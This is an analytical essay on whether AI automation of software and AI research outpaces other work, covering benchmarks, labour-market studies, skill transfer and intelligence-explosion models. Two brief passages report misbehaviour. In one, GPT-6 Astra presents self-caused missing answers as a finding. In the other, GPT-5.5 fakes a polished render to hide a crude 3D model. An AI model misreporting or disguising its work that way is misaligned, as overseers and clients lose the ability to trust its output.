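A fiftyfold gap is fewer than six doublings, so if the horizon for operating a computer doubles every four months, it reaches software's 2025 level in about two years. Driving is different because its horizon also grows more slowly. In three years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows three- or fourfold.

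Software had no clear lead over mathematics or science questions in this comparison. METR also had very little data on the kinds of work where AI does badly. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, attributes 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which reveal little about how well an AI understands office work. And the tests barely measure the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

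The gap has since become harder to measure, because software tasks long enough to challenge the best models are scarce. METR (2026) put the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Some newer tests use much longer tasks. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56 percent of the coding tasks in one such test, MirrorCode. An AI worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human help.

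AI has also become much better at operating computers, so the fiftyfold gap from 2025 may be badly out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. That score can't be converted into a time horizon without knowing how long the tasks take people.

Even an accurate time horizon for software tasks would be a poor guide to other jobs. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and a computer can score the results. Most jobs involve working with other people and have no automatic score.

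### Documents and whole projects

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover more of the economy. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without being told which was which.

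The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of these comparisons. In updated results, the top model reached about 74 percent. Software developers were among the occupations where AI did best, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* also lists editors and government grants specialists. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on tasks from the government, retail and wholesale sectors.

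GDPval's tasks are easier than ordinary office work because the instructions contain everything the AI needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The test also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. This probably overstates AI's ability more in other jobs than in programming, since a coding agent can often find missing context in the code.

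Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a much harder test of the same name, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture and animation. The projects took professionals an average of at least 25 hours each. An AI passes only if human judges think a client would accept its work as no worse than the professional's.

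*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best AI passed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025, the same month as the 47.6 percent result on GDPval. AI was close to matching office professionals on GDPval but almost useless as a replacement for freelancers on the Remote Labor Index. Any estimate of how far other work lags behind software therefore depends heavily on whether "work" means a well-specified document or a finished project.

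By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 of the 240 projects, up from six, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain came from giving the newer models a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised drafts until they improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the professionals' work was worth nearly $600 on average.

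METR's scale doesn't work for this mixture of projects. In coding, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Current models can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Remote work therefore doesn't trail software by a single number of months, since digital art may be almost level with software and music transcription may be far behind.

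In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are still too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

### A research group tests its own jobs

Epoch AI has tried to test something closer to a whole job by giving AI models tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt and no human help.

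The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch AI sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work, or sent it back for changes, if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next versions didn't meet the employee standard either.

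The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment on AI models, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

That mistake is more relevant to AI research than to most office work, since Epoch AI's staff study AI. It suggests that easy and hard tasks are often parts of the same job. A lead in software could therefore overstate the lead in AI research, where people still do much of the planning and interpretation.

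The results also vary between developers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on its software index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra led their test of 11 valuable fields, including law, finance, chip design and AI research, yet they call it bad at software engineering. A model can evidently be the best overall without being the best at programming. But they are comparing Astra with rival models, so it could still be better at software than at law by human standards.

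### The cost of checking

AI can be equally good at two jobs and still save far more time in one of them. In GDPval, professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, while GPT-5 took about four and a half. Experts preferred GPT-5's work 39 percent of the time, but an expert needed 109 minutes to check each result.

If M is the AI's time, R the time to review its work, H the time a person needs and w the AI's success rate, then trying the AI once and redoing any failures by hand takes

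M + R + (1 − w) × H

With these figures, that comes to 360 minutes, so the AI makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. Asking the AI again after each failure until it succeeds takes (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes, which makes the professional 1.39 times as fast.

Now suppose an automatic test cut the review to ten minutes, as tests can for some programming tasks, and nothing else changed.

| How the professional uses the AI | Review takes 109 minutes | Review takes 10 minutes |
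|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then redo failures by hand | 1.1x | 1.5x |
| Repeated attempts until one succeeds | 1.4x | 11x |

The elevenfold gain is too optimistic because it assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success and that the test never misses a fault. METR found that on software tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model failed every time on about a third of them, so repeating those tasks would waste money. Still, easy checking could explain much of why programmers benefit more from AI than other professionals do, even if AI is no better at programming than at other work.

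AI can't yet reliably check most freelance work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human judges on earlier models, but its success rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were two to three times too high. Checking the work properly requires opening the files in professional software and using that software well, which is still difficult for AI. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a crude 3D model. The judge would have had to inspect the 3D model to catch this.

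### What employers and workers use

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. These figures measure how many businesses use AI, so a firm whose staff sometimes draft emails with AI counts as much as one where AI writes all the code. The difference between industries in how much work AI does could therefore be much larger than the difference in adoption.

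Surveys of workers also suggest that most AI use is light. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, unchanged from before. These figures would eventually have to rise a great deal in an economy-first takeoff.

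Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the occupation they resemble. In the September 2025 edition, Appel, McCrory and colleagues put computing and mathematical tasks at 36 percent of use in the Claude app, though only about 3 percent of US workers have such jobs. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the figure overstates software's lead across all AI products. The figure is also more than a year old.

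The same edition separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from assistance, where the user and Claude work on it together. About half of the conversations in the app were automation, compared with 77 percent of the use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software. This difference probably reflects the type of customer as much as the occupation, since a company that connects an AI to its systems usually wants it to run without someone typing replies.

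### The dispute over young programmers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides some evidence of falling employment among young programmers, using data from ADP, a large US payroll company. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held steady. Employment of young customer service workers also fell. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for changes that affected a whole firm.

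The age pattern fits the idea that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks sooner than what they learn on the job. The timing fits less well, because the number of young developers was already falling in late 2023, when AI could fix hardly any real software bugs on its own. Programming assistants may already have made experienced developers more productive, but technology companies also had other reasons to hire fewer beginners. They had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates had risen, and a US tax change had made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes it harder to blame the fall entirely on that industry's troubles.

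Evidence from Denmark points the other way. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, to official records of their pay and hours. It ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. That average could hide a fall in entry-level hiring, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other.

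Both studies use data from before AI could finish large coding projects by itself, so neither is a good guide to 2026. Employment data may also fail to show whether AI research is being automated first, if Erdil and colleagues are right that AI can write most code without eliminating most programmers' jobs.

### Better skills or quicker adoption?

If software is ahead because its employers adopt AI sooner, other occupations could catch up using the AI they already have. They will have to wait for better AI if the reason is that AI is better at software work.

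For well-specified written work, the evidence that computing adopts AI faster is stronger than the evidence that AI is better at software development. Editors and grants specialists were in the same group as software developers on GDPval, and some of AI's best results came from government, retail and wholesale. Yet adoption is unusually high in computing and publishing. The comparison is imperfect because GDPval covers only the desk jobs in each sector, and most retail workers don't have desk jobs. But the GDPval results don't show the large lead that should be visible if AI were much better at software development than at other desk work.

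The evidence that AI is better at software than at other work is much stronger when the other work is long, visual or physical. AI can complete software tasks that take a person days, but it still fails most freelance projects. A manager who is eager to use AI still can't use it to make an animation if no client would accept the result.

Price may widen the gap in use. Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of their test because they expect the best models to matter most where the work is valuable enough to justify the cost. They think Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Employers might therefore keep using cheaper, weaker AI for some jobs long after a better model could have done them.

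Organizations can adopt AI quickly once its work is good enough. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A group that studies AI is likely to notice such a change sooner than most employers. An accounting firm might take years to make the same decision, especially if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

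### Occupations that moved before software

Some ordinary work began to be automated before programming. Machine translation was in everyday use long before language models could fix software faults, although people still translate contracts and novels. Customer service also began using AI early. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,200 support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant before ChatGPT existed. The assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, with larger gains for beginners. These cases fit the economy-first view better than a rule that software always comes first, although neither job requires the range of skills that a researcher needs.

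Driving is the oddest case, because AI took over the whole job in part of one city years before it could write most of a company's code. Waymo has carried passengers in Phoenix without a human driver since 2020. Expanding to another city takes more testing, more vehicles and usually permission from the authorities, while a coding agent that works in one office can be in use in a thousand others the next day.

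## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

AI's lead in software could disappear within months or last for years, depending on how much of automated researchers' progress also helps AI do other jobs. Suppose AI has taken over AI research, and doing the economy's other cognitive work would take 100 times as much effective compute. Suppose also that automated researchers make algorithms 100 times more efficient every year. If all of that improvement helps with ordinary work, automation of that work catches up in a year. If each tenfold improvement counts as only a 26 percent improvement for ordinary work, catching up takes ten years.

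### A map of the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI progress as a directed graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first helps produce the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1 percent.

The core loop in the basic graph is the software feedback loop, which runs from algorithms to AI capability and back to algorithms. A shorter loop runs directly from existing algorithms to the pace of improvement, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find.

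A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak arrow weakens the whole loop. If the loops' strengths add up to more than 1, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate even with no extra researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than "recursive self-improvement", a term some people use for any feedback and others only for full automation.

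Broad capability can fall behind because the core loop includes only narrow capability, the kind that helps find better algorithms. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, so progress in algorithms accelerates. If each 1 percent improvement in algorithms always raises broad capability by the same percentage, however small, broad capability accelerates too. But if each 1 percent improvement also makes the next gain in broad capability 0.3 percent smaller, the total for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, and its growth slows while algorithms keep accelerating.

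Weak carry-over from AI research to other work delays automation of the wider economy. If the carry-over shrinks, perhaps because data on ordinary work is scarce, the wider economy could lag behind until something else changes. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, acceleration is more likely to be narrow.

Skill at one part of AI research might not even carry over to the rest of it. If a training process has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that take few resources to check, after which further gains depend on progress on the other parts.

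### The core loop in numbers

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the core loop by multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort. The third is how much the index rises when algorithms improve. They take this from the effect of training compute, since doubling compute adds about 4.5 points.

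A 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point adds 9 percent to research effort, that effort rises by about 0.6 percent, which eventually makes algorithms another 0.6 percent more efficient. The next round adds about 0.34 percent, and the gains keep shrinking until the total improvement reaches about 2.4 percent. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to add 15 percent to research effort instead of 9.

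The 9 percent figure comes from Anthropic's staff survey, in which the median respondent said Mythos Preview raised research productivity fourfold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that gave engineers no clear benefit. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high.

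An average can hide a recent rise, though. If productivity had grown by only 50 percent over the first ten points, and the rest of the fourfold gain had come in the last six, each of those six would have added about 18 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, and cite OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026) that month, two of the co-authors described their calibration as a very loose first draft and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

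This calculation covers only the core loop. The fuller graph also includes the economic loops through which revenue pays for chips and data, and these count towards the same total. With the core loop at about 0.6, they would have to supply the other 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Customers pay for useful work, so these loops depend on broad capability. The evidence on them is thin and mixed. In one survey of more than 5,000 firms, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over three years, but AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year.

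### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides progress differently, into efficiency (research output per unit of computing power) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). If AI can already do a task, doing it better or with less computing power counts as efficiency in this model.

Research can accelerate by itself only if AI becomes cheaper to run and learns new tasks, and both happen fast enough. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more of them, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

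In the paper, Karthik Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing. The same doubling also makes AI more capable, which raises the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks about elevenfold, when a twofold rise would be enough. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are very uncertain and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

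The wider economy mostly needs AI to become more capable rather than cheaper, at least at first. In Epoch AI's GATE model, once AI labour is unlimited on 30 percent of tasks, making it even cheaper adds nothing, but extending it to another 20 percent of tasks more than doubles the economy's total labour input.

Efficiency becomes important once AI can do a large share of ordinary jobs. By Chan and colleagues' figures for research, OpenAI's chips could do as much work in a day as about 20 million people, which is only a fraction of the US workforce.

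Efficiency gains also carry over to other work more easily than new skills do. A faster way to run a model cuts the cost of everything the model does, including customer service, whereas learning to debug a training run doesn't teach it to calm an angry customer. A research-first takeoff could therefore make AI very cheap for ordinary employers some time before AI could do most of their work.

Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly growing AI capability automates research probably doesn't apply to the wider economy. It combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, which is roughly true of software but not of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

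### Training on one kind of work and testing on another

Researchers can test carry-over directly by training a model on code or mathematics and then evaluating it on other tasks. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects.

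They then trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with questions about law, finance or medicine. Training on those less structured subjects did help with mathematics and code. Perhaps this is because legal questions require both step-by-step logic and weighing conflicting documents, while mathematics problems give practice only in the logic.

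The results also depend on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table gives some of the models' percentage scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 to 25.2 | 17.4 to 21.8 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 to 35.3 | 30.5 to 30.8 |
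| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 to 66.1 | 69.3 to 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 to 22.7 | 43.3 to 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 to 59.6 | 69.3 to 68.1 |

Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. When they sampled 16 answers to each question, the Qwen model used 3.2 different strategies on average before training and 2.7 after. A model that learns to favour what works in mathematics may stop trying an approach that another task requires.

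Results from other experiments were similarly mixed. In *GCPO* (2026), mathematics training lowered tool-use scores by as much as 15 points but did little harm to coding, and sometimes improved it. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that practised learning from textbooks to prove theorems scored 4.5 points higher on reasoning with unfamiliar specialist knowledge, but got worse at carrying out procedures. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than training on worked solutions did, but improved them little.

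A developer can reduce the losses by mixing several subjects into the same training. The lack of gains is stronger evidence that skill does not carry over. But these results come from small models answering short questions, and a large model trained on long projects might learn more general skills.

Some evidence suggests that skill at AI research carries over to other work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open trillion-parameter model on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside tests. On one, whose projects were far longer than any in its training, it went from completing one of 20 to five. Mehta and colleagues conclude from its working logs that it had learned "a way of finishing work". For example, it kept track of every requirement and tested its code against the request rather than its own assumptions.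 Those habits would also be useful in accounting, but all six tests consisted of coding and other command-line work.

The same company, Surge AI, also tried the reverse. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents and calendars, with no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming problems, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent, and it ran formal tests on its code in 73 percent of attempts, up from 38 percent. Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in this result. Part of the gain may also come from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated another AI's successful office work.

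In both this study and *Breaking Barriers*, training on messier work improved performance on code. A research-first takeoff requires skill to carry over in the opposite direction, from code to messier work, and the evidence for that is weaker. None of these studies trained a large model on long coding projects and then tested it on office work, which would be a much more direct test.

### Can automated researchers teach AI other jobs?

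Even if practice at AI research doesn't make a model better at accounting, automated researchers could try to build an AI that learns accounting. They could build simulated workplaces, invent tasks and design ways to score the results. Cunningham and colleagues note that people are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments, and that AI could help design them. A company would also have to train an AI for each job only once, since it can copy the trained model.

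A better general method of learning would do even more. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow research system that, in the course of raising benchmark scores, discovers algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning on the job. An AI with such algorithms could join an accounting firm and learn its practices as a new employee would. The automation curve for the wider economy might then rise steeply after years of lagging behind.

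The simulations may not have to be very realistic. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in one of four simulated settings at a time and tested it in the other three. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than training on household tasks did, even though the household tasks were more like the laboratory ones. Training carried over best from settings that required more planning and presented more information. Adding irrelevant details to what the model saw also helped.

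But Liu and colleagues were mostly trying to limit a loss in performance. In their early experiments, scores in unfamiliar settings fell as training went on. They also point out that simulations are expensive to build and may be infeasible where the work is proprietary. For example, an insurer's claims files are private, as are its reasons for settling one claim and fighting another, and an automated researcher can't recover this information through more reasoning.

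If data matter more than algorithms, automated AI research will help less with ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If so, some apparent improvements in general methods could come from better training data for code and mathematics, which would help little with work at an insurance company.

Slow feedback is another obstacle. *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, a forum discussion, points out that chances to practise very long-term decisions are rare, and that even an AI with a general talent for them needs plans specific to each field. A shop manager may need a year to learn whether a new supplier was a good choice. A simulation could cover that year in seconds, but only if its designers already knew how suppliers and customers behave.

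Automating physical work requires robots, and much of the know-how in the trades has also never been written down. An electrician may recognise a dangerous old installation without being able to list the signs, so an AI would probably have to learn them from recordings or from supervised work in real buildings.

These obstacles affect some jobs much more than others. Automated researchers could probably teach AI to do bookkeeping fairly soon after taking over AI research, because the work happens on a computer and leaves records that software can check. Nursing, construction and management could take years longer. For those jobs, access to workplaces may matter more than better algorithms, and an AI company with many business customers could automate them sooner than a rival with slightly better automated researchers.

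## Whether automated research can speed itself up without economic growth

Suppose AI takes over all of a company's software research while most other work goes on as before. The economy still grows at its usual few percent a year, so the company can't afford many more chips. If better software alone can keep progress accelerating, a research-first takeoff could finish before most jobs change. If it can't, progress will slow until someone pays for more chips, and much of that money would have to come from AI that does ordinary work.

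### When the loop speeds up

Whether progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips depends on r, the returns to software research. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers do the work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. It measures researchers and research relative to that first doubling.

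| Doubling | AI researchers | Research needed, r = 2 | Time, r = 2 | Research needed, r = 0.5 | Time, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| Second | 2 | 1.4 | 8.5 months | 4 | 24 months |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 6 months | 16 | 48 months |

Ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take a little over three years if r is 2 and about a thousand years if r is 0.5.

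### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold improvement would take more than six years with r at 1.2 and about three and a half with r at 1.9.

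*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI essay, finds a substantial chance that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but argues that these estimates are unreliable because the data are weak and the standard model is misspecified.

Estimates of r that count only researchers are probably too high, because some of the progress came from researchers having more chips to work with every year. Suppose software efficiency doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once and their computing power grew eightfold. Counting only the researchers, r is 2. If researchers and computing power matter equally, research effort quadrupled, and r is only 1.

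A later paper by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. This isn't independent confirmation, because both papers come from the research group Forethought and, according to Davidson and Houlden, draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

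In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen in one year or less about 60 percent of the time, and at least ten years of progress happen in that period about 20 percent of the time. Some of this speed does not depend on r, because they also assume that full automation would initially make progress between 2 and 32 times as fast.

A feedback loop that eventually slows down could still produce several years of progress in one year. An eightfold speedup would cut the time for the first doubling from eight months to one. Even with r at 0.8, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, the company would get seven doublings in about a year, compared with more than four and a half years at the old pace.

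### Why experiments may limit the loop

The arithmetic so far leaves out experiments, which need computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, adding AI researchers doesn't automatically increase the number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that training new models and running the AI researchers also take computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how much this matters. The key parameter in their model is σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power.

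- If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments by designing and choosing them more carefully. The loop accelerates if r is above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher. It has to exceed 2 if labour and computing power contribute equally, and all of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite fall short of that.
- If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas got *easier* to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

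To estimate σ, they studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power was getting much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. When they measured raw computing power, companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee for every 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of computing power. That makes σ about 2.6, so labour can easily replace computing power.

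Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs, and this time estimated σ at −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

Both calculations describe the same shift in spending from staff to chips. If researchers need raw computing power, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when they can easily switch to it. If researchers instead need near-frontier experiments, the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than pay. Companies then spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

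It is hard to choose between the two calculations. The one with raw computing power uses better data. But if it were right, the answer should have stayed the same after taking the size of training runs into account, and instead it changed completely.

The calculation with large experiments depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong because this ratio fixes the number of large experiments by assumption. Both figures also use only 27 observations from four companies, so I wouldn't put much weight on either.

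Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That helps if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but not if they need experiments close to the size of the largest training run. A company that uses all its chips to train its best model can't run any more experiments of that size than before.

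A lot therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a run a thousandth of the size reliably predicts the result of the full one, a company can do a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this raises the ceiling only once, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments would keep raising it. Small experiments may not be informative for some methods, such as those that one of Owen's interviewees had seen work only on large models.

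The Epoch AI essay concludes that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress on the dispute. A useful experiment would vary labour and computing power separately, for example by giving similar teams of AI agents the same training problem but very different computing budgets. If the teams with small budgets kept up when they had more agents or more time to think, σ would be high. The experimenters would also have to test the winning methods on much larger models, since a trick that works only on small ones would make computing power look less important than it is.

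### Training time

Even a company with plenty of chips may have to wait months for each new model to finish training. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms can also shorten training runs. But a company can use a doubling of efficiency to halve the training time or to train a better model in the same time, and it can't get the full benefit of both.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how much this delay matters. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. Most models of the loop leave this time out and treat progress as continuous. In those models, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date if r is above 1, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally.

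When the model includes the time each generation takes, efficiency can become infinite in a finite time only if generations shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no generation can be shorter than six months, at most two doublings can happen each year.

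Progress could keep accelerating despite a minimum generation time if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last. But Ord thinks it quite plausible that each would improve AI by roughly the same proportion. In that case, progress would speed up while generations got shorter, continue at a fast but steady rate once they reached the minimum length, and level off as AI approached some limit.

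That steady rate could still be very fast. If each generation doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow twofold a year with yearly generations, 16-fold with quarterly ones and about 4,000-fold with monthly ones. The shortest loops probably can't produce such rates by themselves. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

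A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By his estimate, a 1 percent improvement in software at the loop's current strength would lead to further improvements of only 0.1 to 0.25 percent in total. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the core loop implies about 1.4 percent, so even people who think the loop falls short disagree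 widely about by how much.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons, including that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, according to OpenAI's data. This may not stay true for long. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

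Naam also argues that research has diminishing returns, so faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. Smith describes similar findings by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who calculate that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Rising costs don't rule out automated research speeding itself up, because in the table above progress accelerates when r is 2 even though research gets harder.

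The resources needed for a "unit" of progress also depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The same improvement is exponential if you measure it by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* raises the more practical objection that adding agents and computing power also adds friction and repeated work. This is a good reason to doubt that a million AI researchers would achieve a million times as much as one. Estimates of r based on headcount already reflect some duplication among people, but copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do.

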